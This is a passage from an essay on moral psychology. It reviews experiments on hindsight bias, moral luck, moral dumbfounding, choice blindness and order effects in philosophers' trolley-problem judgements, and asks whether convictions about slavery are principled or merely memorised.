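| Lending state money to an old family firm | The loss of 5,000 jobs | Bankruptcy for start-ups that needed the money |

About a third of the participants read only this much. The rest were also told that the action had gone ahead and whether the side effect had followed. Nobody learned whether the famine or flood had come, or whether the action had worked. Participants first judged whether the action was permissible. Then they estimated how likely the side effect had been, and the researchers told those who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't.

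| What participants knew | Judged the action impermissible | Average estimate of the side effect's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the outcome | 31% | 45.7% |
| The side effect occurred | 43% | 61.3% |
| The side effect did not occur | 19% | 28.5% |

Participants who knew that the side effect had occurred were more than twice as likely to condemn the action as those who knew that it hadn't, although the decision-maker had the same information in both versions. The loan to the family firm was an exception. Participants who didn't know its outcome gave the highest estimates of the risk, for reasons Fleischhut and colleagues couldn't explain, and were also the most likely to condemn the loan.

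Across all the dilemmas, people who thought the side effect more likely tended to find the action less permissible. The correlation was moderate overall (−0.39), strong for the corn (−0.66) and weak for the threat to the kidnapper (−0.19). It doesn't prove that the estimates produced the verdicts, because participants gave their verdicts first and some may have chosen an estimate to match.

The researchers also asked participants for the most important reason behind each verdict. Of the 671 participants, 274 said they had weighed the benefits against the costs, and in this group knowing the outcome changed both the probability estimates and the verdicts. The other 397 chose a different reason, such as the size of the threat or a belief that the action was wrong in itself. Knowing the outcome distorted their estimates too, but had no reliable effect on their verdicts. This makes sense, because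 someone who thinks it wrong to threaten a prisoner whatever the consequences doesn't need to know how likely he was to go free.

A woman who weighs famine against allergies is applying a general consideration to a case that nobody has judged for her. Her verdict isn't robust with respect to the outcome, but it changes because she misjudges a probability that matters on her own principle, not because other people have changed their verdicts, as Nora's would. The split between the 397 and the 274 therefore doesn't show who had principled commitments and who had memorised convictions.

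### From a drowned child to a harsher verdict

Philosophers call these cases "moral luck". Two people do the same thing in the same frame of mind, but only one causes a disaster. Many of us are inclined to blame the unlucky one more, but we also tend to think people are responsible only for what they can control.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested this with a story about a mother who is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub, believes that he will, and leaves him alone for five minutes. In one version, the mother is called Anna and returns to find that he has drowned. In the other, she is called Beth and finds him standing where she left him. In one of their experiments, 566 participants read about either Anna or Beth. The table gives their average answers.

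| Question | Beth, whose son is safe | Anna, whose son drowns |
|---|---|---|
| How probable was an accident? | 47.4% | 58.8% |
| Should she have believed an accident was highly probable? (1–7) | 5.18 | 5.72 |
| How wrong was it to leave him? (1–7) | 5.17 | 6.00 |
| How much punishment does she deserve? (1–7) | 3.15 | 4.60 |

Kneer and Machery explain the harsher verdict on Anna roughly as follows. A reader who knows that the boy drowned thinks, looking back, that an accident was about 11 points more likely. That would have given Anna more reason to see it coming, so her negligence rating rises by about half a point. If she was more negligent, it was worse of her to leave, so the wrongness rating rises by 0.83. Participants did not think that Anna had known or believed more about the danger than Beth had, only that she should have.

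This can't be the whole explanation for the bath story. We can compare the four differences by dividing each by the standard deviation of the ratings (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The result, called Cohen's *d*, is 0.41 for probability, 0.30 for negligence, 0.52 for wrongness and 0.76 for punishment. If the boy's death made leaving him seem worse only because it made Anna seem more negligent, we would expect the effect on wrongness to be no larger than the effect on negligence, but it is a good deal larger. Kneer and Machery allow that some of the effect may be direct. In a second story, about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead, they found no sign of a direct effect on wrongness or blame, but the deaths of three children still affected judgements about punishment directly.

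### Seeing both endings

In another experiment, 95 people read about Anna and Beth one after the other and rated both. This time, 89 per cent rated the two mothers' actions equally wrong and 87 per cent rated the mothers equally blameworthy, though only 64 per cent thought they deserved the same punishment. The results for the toymaker were similar. Kneer and Machery conclude that most people don't believe luck affects wrongness or blame, and that people who judge Anna alone are making a mistake by their own standards, much as a fluent speaker can misread a confusing sentence.

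Some of the agreement may arise because participants who see two stories with different endings guess that the experimenter is checking whether they are consistent. But when the researchers put the principle to 121 other people without any story, about three quarters still agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally to blame. The effect of the outcome shrank once participants had read both endings, whereas in Quintelier's study of the two ships, the effect of custom was clear only once participants had read about both ships. People who notice a difference in custom sometimes think it matters, but most people who notice a difference in luck think it doesn't, at least for blame.

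In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022), Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) with 2,043 participants to look for ways to reduce the effect. Their main story concerns Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers lodge beside a river that flooded two years ago. She believes it won't flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

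Participants who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely. They also thought Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year, had been more negligent, and was more to blame. When the researchers controlled for the first two differences, the deaths had no significant further effect on blame, but about two thirds of their effect on punishment remained. The researchers then tried several changes to the procedure. The table gives the difference between the two endings, again as Cohen's *d*.

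| What participants did | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the chance of a flood before reading the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Judged both endings side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's statement that the chance had been 5 per cent | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the chance beforehand helped least, and it made no significant difference to blame when Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those for a second story, about a man who speeds through a crossroads. Having an alternative ending in mind helped much more, and so did reading the expert's statement. The expert's statement also gives stronger evidence about causes than the correlations do, because the researchers set the probability themselves, at 5 per cent. The difference in negligence was then no longer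 significant. More than half of the participants nonetheless put the chance above the 5 per cent they had just read, and they still blamed Ms Russel somewhat more when people had died. So probability explains a good part of the effect on blame, but some of it seems to come from the deaths themselves.

### Good acts that succeed or fail

People don't always judge an act more harshly when it ends badly. In *Moral hindsight for good actions and the effects of imagined alternatives*, Byrne and Timmons (2018) asked about acts that people already regard as good, such as Ann running into traffic to save Jill, who has fallen in front of an oncoming truck. Participants agreed more strongly that Ann should do this when they knew Jill had escaped with bruises. They did not agree any less when they knew Jill had suffered life-threatening injuries.

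Participants also agreed more strongly that Ann should act when they read that Jill would have fared worse without her, and less strongly when they read that Jill would have fared the same. Byrne and Timmons take this as evidence that people work out what the action caused. If they were only reacting to an unpleasant ending, Jill's injuries should have counted against Ann.

A reader who knows that abolition succeeded may similarly feel more strongly that people ought to have joined the abolitionists. She would have no matching reason to think less of the four Quakers at Germantown because their protest failed. But this comparison assumes that she already thinks opposing slavery was good. Most white people in Charleston in 1830 would not have considered helping a runaway comparable to pulling someone out of the road, and the experiment can't show how they would have judged it.

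### How an act ends and how a dispute ends

Someone who knows that abolition won knows both how slavery ended and that people later agreed it was wrong. If planters had given up slavery because machines were cheaper, and everyone today still thought it had been acceptable, we would know how it ended without having learned that it was wrong. The experiments in this section test only the effect of knowing the outcome. Fischhoff told his students who won the war in Nepal but not who deserved to win, and nobody told the participants in the bath study what other people thought of Anna.

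These studies also don't measure hindsight about moral views. To do that, researchers would have to ask people what they would have thought of an act if they hadn't known something, and compare their answers with those of people who didn't know it. Fleischhut and colleagues did this for the probability of the side effects, but for permissibility they asked only for participants' current judgments. Both studies of moral luck also measured how people judge now. A student who says she would have been an abolitionist is instead making a claim about how she would have judged without present-day knowledge.

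The closest evidence is about memory for predictions. Fischhoff reports that in early 1972 he and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower chances to events they believed had not. People might well misremember their old moral opinions in the same way once public opinion had moved, but predictions differ from moral views, and a person may have reason to be embarrassed about one and not the other.

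Learning the accepted answer to a factual question is a little more like learning a moral consensus. In a 2023 study that *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate, Groß and colleagues found that people who learn the true answers remember their own earlier guesses as closer to the truth than they were. This also happened when people learned only the answers to other questions on the same subject, and they got better at estimating new items too. If moral learning works like this, somebody could overestimate how early she saw that slavery was wrong and still have become a better judge of cases like the brickworks, so her exaggerated memory would not show that her conviction was memorised.

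Hindsight bias applies most directly to the factual predictions in the debate over slavery. Nicholas Biddle's forecasts of emancipation's effects on the country look sillier now than they may have to an intelligent reader around 1800. A student who underestimates how plausible they seemed will also underestimate how easily they could have persuaded her. Hindsight bias also applies to her sense of how the dispute would end. In a study of hindsight about the 2020 American election, Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) distinguish the belief that an event was bound to happen from the belief that one could have foreseen it. Someone can hold either belief about abolition, or neither, and still think slavery wrong.

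Knowing the outcome probably also affects which people and arguments we notice. Fischhoff's students judged a detail about British officers more important when they thought the British had won. Fischhoff also quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians drag "into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Benjamin Lay's book is easy to find today because his side won. A Philadelphia Quaker in 1738 would have known Lay as a man the Society had just disowned, and would also have known several respected Friends who owned slaves. Anyone who imagines herself in that Quaker's place after reading mostly about Lay will think the right answer was easier to find than it was.

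Imagining the other ending helped in the story of the flood, and we can try the same with history. Suppose the Confederacy had won the Civil War and slavery had lasted another century. Most people would presumably say that slavery would still have been wrong. That is some evidence that their verdict doesn't depend on the outcome, but they would be giving it with knowledge of the present consensus. Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, also point out that because nobody can prove what might have been, people can imagine whatever fits their existing beliefs and then use it to justify the judgements they prefer. An expert could put the chance of the flood at 5 per cent, but no expert can give a comparable figure for what would have happened to slavery.

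Slavery also differs from all the stories about luck, in which the harm was uncertain. Anna's son might have stayed where she left him, and Ms Russel's river might have stayed low. The outcome influenced participants' verdicts largely by changing how likely they thought the harm had been. When an auction sells a mother away from her children, the harm is part of the act, and the buyer can see it happen. Learning that the country abolished slavery decades later gives us no reason to revise the chance that she suffered. So even if outcomes affect our judgements of risky choices as much as these experiments suggest, we have little reason to expect forgetting about abolition to change anyone's verdict that the sale was wrong, though forgetting the consensus might.

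Our judgement of the buyer is more vulnerable. Participants blamed Anna more because they thought she should have seen the accident coming. Similarly, a reader today who finds it obvious that slavery was wrong may blame slaveholders more because she thinks they should have seen it too. This is only an analogy, since failing to foresee an accident is different from failing to recognise a wrong. But it bears on the dispute between Rosen and Moody-Adams about whether slaveholders could fairly plead ignorance. A modern reader's feeling that the answer was obvious is weak evidence that slaveholders were avoiding the question, because she would probably feel the same if the answer had been hard to see at the time. The minutes of the 1688 Quaker meetings are better evidence, because the people who wrote them didn't know how the dispute would end.

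## Asking people for the reasons behind their values

Most of the experiments so far compared people's verdicts and paid little attention to their reasons. But we first told Nora and Tomas apart by their answers when asked why slavery was wrong, so it seems natural to test other people's convictions the same way. Psychologists have asked people to list their reasons, argued with them until they had no reasons left, and even tricked them into defending answers they never gave. What we can learn from these studies depends on whether reasons produce moral judgements or only accompany them.

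### Kohlberg, Haidt and the order of events

Lawrence Kohlberg, Turiel's teacher, thought that reasoning gives moral judgement its structure. He gave children dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored the reasoning behind their answers. In *Morality*, Jonathan Haidt summarises the progression Kohlberg found. Children first think an action is wrong if it is punished, though Turiel disputed this stage. They later judge an action by whether it fits the rules of their society, which Kohlberg called conventional reasoning. At the highest, postconventional stages, which many adolescents never reach, people look beyond their society and justify its rules by universal principles of justice.

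On this scheme Nora is conventional and Tomas is postconventional, and a trained listener could tell which was which. But Haidt notes that Western conservatives tend to score poorly on Kohlberg's measures, and that their scores go up when researchers tell them to answer as a political liberal would. They evidently knew the higher-stage reasons but didn't think they were the right ones to give. Haidt takes this as a sign that Kohlberg built a liberal view of morality into the scale. The finding also means that a student who has picked up the language of universal justice could score well by repeating it.

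Haidt's own theory, the social intuitionist model of 2001, holds that moral judgement usually comes before reasoning. He compares it to judging a painting, where a feeling that something is good or bad appears suddenly and the person isn't aware of having weighed any evidence. He thinks people reason about morality mainly to support an intuition they already have, or to settle the rare cases where two intuitions conflict. He told The Believer magazine that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes".

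Even if Haidt is right about this, some of our convictions may not be memorised. An intuition can be quick and still respond to what makes an act wrong, as Williamson thinks happens when we recognise cruelty. If Tomas feels revulsion at the brickworks before he can say anything about it, we still need to know whether he is reacting to the trapped labourers or to what his friends would think.

### Listing reasons for a value

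Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that most people have very little to say in support of their values, which are abstract ideals such as freedom, equality and helpfulness. The title refers to cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who studied examples such as the belief that it is good to brush your teeth every day. In *Values with Greg Maio*, an interview on the Opinion Science podcast, Maio recalls that McGuire's participants agreed strongly with these beliefs but often couldn't justify them, and that a paragraph or two of counterarguments quickly changed their minds.

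A rating scale can easily show that people agree with a value. Maio and Olson tested indirectly whether people lacked reasons for their values, by asking participants to analyse their reasons for particular values and checking whether their ratings of those values changed. Someone who already has reasons should only be reminded of them, so her rating should stay the same. Someone who has to come up with reasons on the spot may change her rating to fit them.

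The ratings did change. In a second experiment, they changed only among participants who had not been given supporting reasons. In a third, the effect appeared across people who differed on a range of psychological measures. In that experiment, analysing reasons also made value ratings a poorer guide to related attitudes, but only among high self-monitors, people who habitually adjust their behaviour to their audience.

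This may not show that people lacked reasons. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) describe how explaining an attitude may change it. Someone likes a Monet, but when she thinks about why, the easiest things to put into words are that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject, so for a while she likes the painting less. She was presumably responding to something in it that she couldn't describe. Sliwa's Julie, who acts well but can't say why, might similarly rate fairness lower after ten minutes of trying to explain it. The second experiment doesn't rule this out, because ready-made reasons would help someone who can't express her reasons as much as someone who has none.

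A value also differs from a verdict based on it. Maio told Opinion Science that people use values as "backstops for arguments" and can rarely go further. Somebody who can't say why equality matters may still condemn slavery *because* of equality, and see that the same objection applies to the brickworks. As Timmons argues, reasons have to stop somewhere. Tomas's whole case rests on the belief that what the enslaved woman wants matters too, which would probably count as a truism by Maio and Olson's criteria.

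Frost (2006), in *The Use of Social Values*, a thesis that Maio co-supervised, reports that Maio and Olson think values get their importance from people's strong feelings about them and memories of having acted on them, rather than from reasons. They also think people don't bother to build a case for something nobody disputes. This is close to Mill's account of dead dogma, except that Mill expected the feeling to fade along with the reasons.

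### Rehearsing a defence

Maio expected this attachment to protect values from attack even when people couldn't defend them. He gave participants a couple of pages he had written against equality, using disputes of the time about hiring and quotas. But their ratings of equality moved by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, as he remembers it.

Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, then tried to prevent the damage. They used McGuire's inoculation theory, which holds that people can build resistance to persuasion by practising on arguments beforehand. Some participants came up with arguments for equality or rebutted arguments against it, while others prepared nothing. Everyone then read a message attacking equality, which persuaded the prepared participants less. In a second experiment, simply reading reasons for or against equality also helped, and participants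 who had both read reasons and worked out rebuttals resisted the most. The preparation seems to have worked by leading people to argue back.

The exercise can't show whether the participants ended up with a principled commitment, though Mill would have approved of it. If reading someone else's reasons makes people harder to persuade, they can finish having memorised both a value and the arguments for it. The method presumably works for bad causes too. A schoolboy in Charleston who had practised answering abolitionists would have been harder to persuade that slavery was wrong. Moving towards the opposing view isn't always a fault, since a reader who finds a good point about quotas in the message has some reason to reconsider.

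A better test is whether the reasons help with a case that nobody has rehearsed. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009), in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, asked participants to think about an example of equality and then divide points between members of groups created for the study. Participants divided the points more equally after thinking about a typical example than after thinking about an unusual one or merely being reminded of the value. This held even when they had come up with reasons for valuing equality in the example. The experiment measured conduct, so it doesn't directly show people's judgements. Still, it suggests that an abstract value has more effect when people think of it through familiar examples, and we would expect Nora to hold her belief that slavery is wrong through such examples.

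### A story written to leave no reasons

The best-known attempt to question people until they run out of reasons appears in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a departmental report from Lund University. The researchers interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, an adult brother and sister on holiday decide to have sex once, out of curiosity. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory takes home flesh from a body that is about to be discarded, and eats it. The researchers also offered the students two dollars to sign a piece of paper selling their soul to the experimenter. A note at the bottom said that it was not a binding contract.

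The interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student objected that the siblings might have a disabled child, he pointed out that they had used contraception. If she said they would be hurt, he replied that they hadn't been, and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. At the start 20 per cent of the students thought what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others gave up one reason after another, then said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Some students were flustered, but others were what Scott Murphy, who ran the interviews, called "comfortably dumbfounded".

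The remaining 68 per cent covers everyone who kept the verdict, including anyone who still had a reason for it, so it is not the proportion who were dumbfounded.

The dumbfounded students' verdicts were, in a sense, extremely robust, since they survived the loss of every argument the students had offered. Mill's stubborn believer would hold on to a verdict just as firmly in the interview. We would normally count it in a conviction's favour that it doesn't depend on stock arguments, but here it makes the conviction look less principled, because nothing seems to be left for it to follow from.

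### Whether the students believed the story

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) gave the simpler explanation that the students did have a reason, because they never accepted that the siblings had done no harm. Royzman and colleagues first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable four parts of the story were, from 0 to 100.

| What the story asks readers to believe | Average rating |
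|---|---|
| The siblings will keep it a secret | 83 |
| They will never do it again | 37 |
| It will not damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

They then interviewed 28 other undergraduates, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. These students could choose reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer next declared it "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur" and asked for their reasons again. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria, many of the students were dumbfounded.

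Yet when the students were asked directly, all 21 said they couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewers pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, and all 17 admitted that they shouldn't have dropped their earlier reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to drop them, or had assumed they had to answer as if no harm were possible. Some had even dropped the reason that the siblings *could* have been harmed, although the interviewer had said nothing to answer it. That reason can stand even if no harm was done, just as we can condemn a drunk driver who got home safely.

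In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason for their verdict. They gave 53 undergraduates surveys several weeks apart. Only 14 believed both that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Four of them had nevertheless said that the act was not OK. When interviewers showed them the inconsistency, one changed her verdict and another gave up the principle about harm. A third explained that he had only been reporting what most people think. That left one person in 53 who kept the verdict and could not reconcile it with his other beliefs.

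The second study gives convincing evidence that the interviewer changed what students were willing to say much more than what they believed. It is less clear whether students judged the act wrong because they did not believe the siblings would be unharmed. Royzman and colleagues accept that people often infer harm from wrongness, so some students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they already thought the act was wrong.

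In the third study, 42 per cent of the students chose the statement that violating "an established moral norm" for fun is inherently wrong, even if nobody is harmed. Royzman and colleagues reasonably treat this as a principle that could support condemning the siblings, but it doesn't help with our question. A person who relies on it will change her verdict when the established norm changes, even if the siblings and their circumstances stay the same. That is close to Nora's position on slavery. She could have a reason, apply it consistently and never be dumbfounded, while her conviction remained memorised. Some of these students probably had other reasons too, since about 71 per cent of those who chose the statement mentioned bad consequences for people in general when asked for a further reason.

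### Having a reason and using it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, studied the question with larger samples. They replaced the interviewer with a series of counterarguments on a screen, followed by a statement defending the act and a choice of three answers: there is nothing wrong with it, it is wrong and I can give a valid reason, or it is wrong but I can't think of a reason. In two of their studies, dumbfounding rates on the strict measure were 20 and 16 per cent. They rose to 32 and 24 per cent when the researchers also counted people whose reason amounted to "it's just wrong". All four rates are well below 68 per cent and well above one in 53.

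McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied to Royzman in *Reasons or rationalizations*, arguing that ticking a reason on a list is weak evidence that it guides a person's judgement. They also objected to the final interviews. Four dumbfounded students in 53 is significantly more than none, and the number fell to one only after interviewers had pointed out the inconsistencies and invited the students to revise their answers. The interviewers may have removed the dumbfounding through the same kind of social pressure that Royzman had blamed for producing it. If even one student really was dumbfounded, a statistical comparison with zero can't show that dumbfounding doesn't exist.

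McHugh and his colleagues proposed a stricter test. In their first study, a participant counted as having a reason only if she wrote it down unprompted and later endorsed it. In the second, people who appealed to harm also had to apply that reason consistently in other situations. Few participants met all these conditions, and dumbfounding reappeared. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later estimated in *Just wrong?* that Royzman's criteria wrongly excluded people at a rate of 50 per cent, against less than 10 per cent for their own criteria.

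The requirement of consistency is an improvement. If someone condemns the siblings because they risked hurting each other, we should expect her to be similarly worried by other people who run comparable risks for fun. Such consistency resembles the abilities on Hills's list that are hardest to fake. The requirement to write the reason down, which Julie would always fail, is more questionable because it assumes that an unstated reason plays no part in a person's judgment.

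McHugh and colleagues also offer an explanation of dumbfounding in the 2023 paper. They think people learn to classify acts as right or wrong largely through practice, often without anyone mentioning why. You might change the subject when a colleague starts to gossip, and so treat gossip as bad without calling it bad. Taboo subjects are rarely discussed, so people classify them confidently but never hear the reasons. In January 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament rejected a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults in less than a minute, without debating the petition's arguments. The chair reportedly called the idea "abhorrent".

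This would be one way to acquire a memorised conviction, but most people today don't acquire their convictions about slavery this way. Schools discuss slavery at length, and Nora has probably heard a dozen reasons why it was wrong, so an interviewer might never dumbfound her. The method is better at finding convictions that nobody has talked about than convictions that depend on what other people think.

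### Defending the opposite answer

A missing reason doesn't show that a conviction is memorised, and *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, casts doubt on whether a good reason shows that it is principled. The researchers asked passers-by in Sweden to fill in a survey on a clipboard, marking how far they agreed with statements about general moral principles or current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue lifted off a strip of paper carrying some of the statements and exposed new versions that said the opposite. Participants then went back over their answers with the experimenter. Their marks hadn't changed, but on the reversed statements they now indicated agreement with views the participants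 had just rejected, or disagreement with views they had just accepted.

Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the two. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched answer "choice blindness". Many participants then argued coherently for the reversed position. They can't have been reporting the reasons that led to their original answers, since their arguments supported the opposite ones.

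Some of them may have seen merit in both sides from the beginning. Someone who thinks surveillance is a close question can argue for either answer without making anything up, and her own pen mark is fair evidence of which way she leaned. It is much harder to imagine a participant calmly defending slavery because the form appeared to show she approved of it. But a participant would notice that switch whether she understood what was wrong with slavery or had only memorised the right answer, so the trick couldn't distinguish Nora from Tomas.

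People also choose values to suit positions they already hold. Frost describes a study in which Kristiansen and Zanna found that opponents and supporters of abortion rights considered different values relevant to the issue, beyond any difference in how important they thought those values were. Kristiansen and Zanna thought it more likely that people were using the values to justify positions they had reached in some other way than that the values had shaped those positions.

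When Tomas says slavery is wrong because it puts one person wholly at the disposal of another, his explanation alone doesn't prove that this is why he believes it, since he could have come up with the reason when we asked. Better evidence is that he noticed the same wrong at the brickworks, where nobody had given him an answer to defend.

### Principles without words

People often follow rules they can't state. Most English speakers would say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus", but few could explain the rule. Moral intuitions might work similarly if people develop them through practice, and the philosopher Lacewing discusses how training could shape them into a kind of expertise. Haidt's account of quick intuition would then fit someone with this expertise as well as it fits a bigot. To find out which of the two we are dealing with, we should change details of the case and see which changes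 alter the person's verdict.

Ruth Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes experiments that come close to this. Participants rated the moral acceptability of acts such as an airline passenger refusing to sit next to a Muslim man and telling the stewardess to move him. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave these acts about 5 to 10. They then completed the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…" and rated the act again, given the circumstances they had imagined. The ratings rose to about 45 to 50, even when participants had only 20 seconds to read the story and jot something down. Participants who only labelled the act, for example as "racism", condemned it as strongly as before.

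Byrne presents this as evidence of how flexible moral judgement is. The completed sentences may be more informative than the ratings. Participants typically supposed that the Muslim man had been rude, or that he had been behaving threateningly and the passenger wanted to protect other people. They thus removed the prejudice or added a competing moral reason. To do that in 20 seconds, they must have had some grasp of what made the original act wrong, whether or not they could have explained it to an interviewer. If they condemned the passenger only because everybody else does, we might have expected them to imagine a world with very different norms, but they rarely did.

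They may also have known that "if everyone thought it was fine" is not a respectable answer, and they will have heard a lot about religious prejudice. But the task could be adapted. Suppose we asked Nora and Tomas to complete the same sentence about a woman being sold at a Charleston auction. Tomas might say that it would be acceptable if she were an actress and the auction were a scene in a play, because then nobody would own her afterwards and she could go home. If all Nora could think of was that people saw things differently in those days, we would learn more about her conviction than by asking her to defend it.

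## Philosophers, trolley problems and the order of examples

Tomas recognised the wrong at the brickworks without help. Professional ethicists make moral judgements for a living. They propose general principles, invent cases to test them, and argue in print about whether a principle gives the right answer. If anyone's moral verdicts follow from principles, theirs should. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested this by changing the order in which people read two examples, which is not part of any moral principle.

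### The switch and the footbridge

Their best-known examples were trolley problems. In the switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into the boxcar's path. His body will slow it, but he will die. Most people accept pulling the lever and object to pushing the man, although both acts kill one person and save five. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) recounts that in Philippa Foot's original version, the driver made the choice. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander and added the footbridge case.

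The traditional explanation for the difference is the doctrine of double effect, which dates back at least to Thomas Aquinas. On this view, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than to harm them as a side effect that you foresee but don't need. If the side-track happened to be empty, pulling the lever would work just as well. If the bridge happened to be empty, the five would die, because the plan needs the man. (Strictly, it needs his weight and not his death, so defenders of the doctrine have to explain why using his body is close enough.)

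Many philosophers reject the doctrine, but the question here is whether the people who accept it use it to reach their verdicts, not whether it is true.

### Changing the order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared philosophers with academics from other fields and with people who had no advanced degree. Participants rated the acts in several pairs of cases about trolleys, moral luck, or harming someone as opposed to failing to help. The order of the cases affected all three groups' ratings by similar amounts.

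*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) explains how the order of trolley cases affected people's judgments. People who read the footbridge case first thought it was bad to push the man, and then tended to rate pulling the lever as equally bad. People who read the switch case first mostly accepted pulling the lever, but this didn't lead them to accept pushing the man, and only about half rated the two acts the same. Overall, philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics were no less affected by the order.

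At the end, participants said whether using one person's death as a means to save several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Sixty-two per cent of the philosophers who had read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine by answering "worse", compared with 46 per cent of those who had read the footbridge case first. The order of the moral luck cases mattered too. Seventy per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that encouraged people to distinguish the cases, compared with 28 per cent when both came in the opposite order. For ethicists the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

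Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophers are better at finding principles to fit their verdicts than at applying principles consistently. If he is right, some of them made up their reasons after reaching their verdicts, much as ordinary people do, though with better principles to draw on.

In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would make the effect go away. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read the switch case and one other, either a footbridge case or a version in which pulling a lever drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. The table gives the average ratings for both groups combined, on a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally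 bad"), with 4 as neutral.

| Case | Read first | Read second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The order moved the average verdict on the switch from mildly good to very slightly bad. When the switch came first, 24 per cent of people rated it the same as the footbridge, compared with 45 per cent when it came second. For the switch and the trapdoor, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. The effect of order was not significantly smaller among philosophers.

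Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long as the others and were more likely to rate the two acts differently, but the order affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among the 77 per cent of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine, or the 20 per cent who claimed expertise on them. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two acts the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the switch case came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say these results surprised them.

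However, the 2015 study didn't reproduce the effect on the doctrine. About 60 per cent of philosophers endorsed it whichever case they had read first. Only 66 of the philosophers had taken a version close to the original and didn't know of earlier research on philosophers' answers, so this is weak evidence against the first result. We can be fairly confident that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases, but much less confident that it changes their principles.

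That matters because the shift in verdicts has a more charitable explanation. Sam Rickless, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggested that people who read the switch case first may notice mainly that the bystander diverts an existing threat, whereas people who read the footbridge case first may notice mainly that he does something that kills. Both features could be morally relevant. Participants rated the first act before reading about the second, so they might reasonably have noticed more by the time they rated the second. They answered the question about the doctrine after reading both cases, when they all had the same information. That question is therefore the fairer test of whether principles guided their verdicts, and the two studies got different results on it.

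### Why they didn't just remember

A philosopher who has taught the footbridge case for ten years should already have an answer to it. Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that we would expect such a philosopher to repeat that answer whatever they had read a minute earlier, even if their intuitions were no better than anyone else's. Some philosophers evidently didn't, and this needs explaining. They may not really have been experts, or they may have rushed through the survey without recognising the cases. They may never have settled on a view and answered only because the survey required it. Or their views may change from one occasion to the next, which Rini thinks threatens their claim to expertise only if they don't realise it.

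Rini was writing about the 2012 results, and the later study partly addresses her objection. Forty per cent of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine before taking part, and the order affected them no less than the rest. Rini's proposed test would still be better. It would ask the same philosophers on two occasions and let them answer that they have no settled view.

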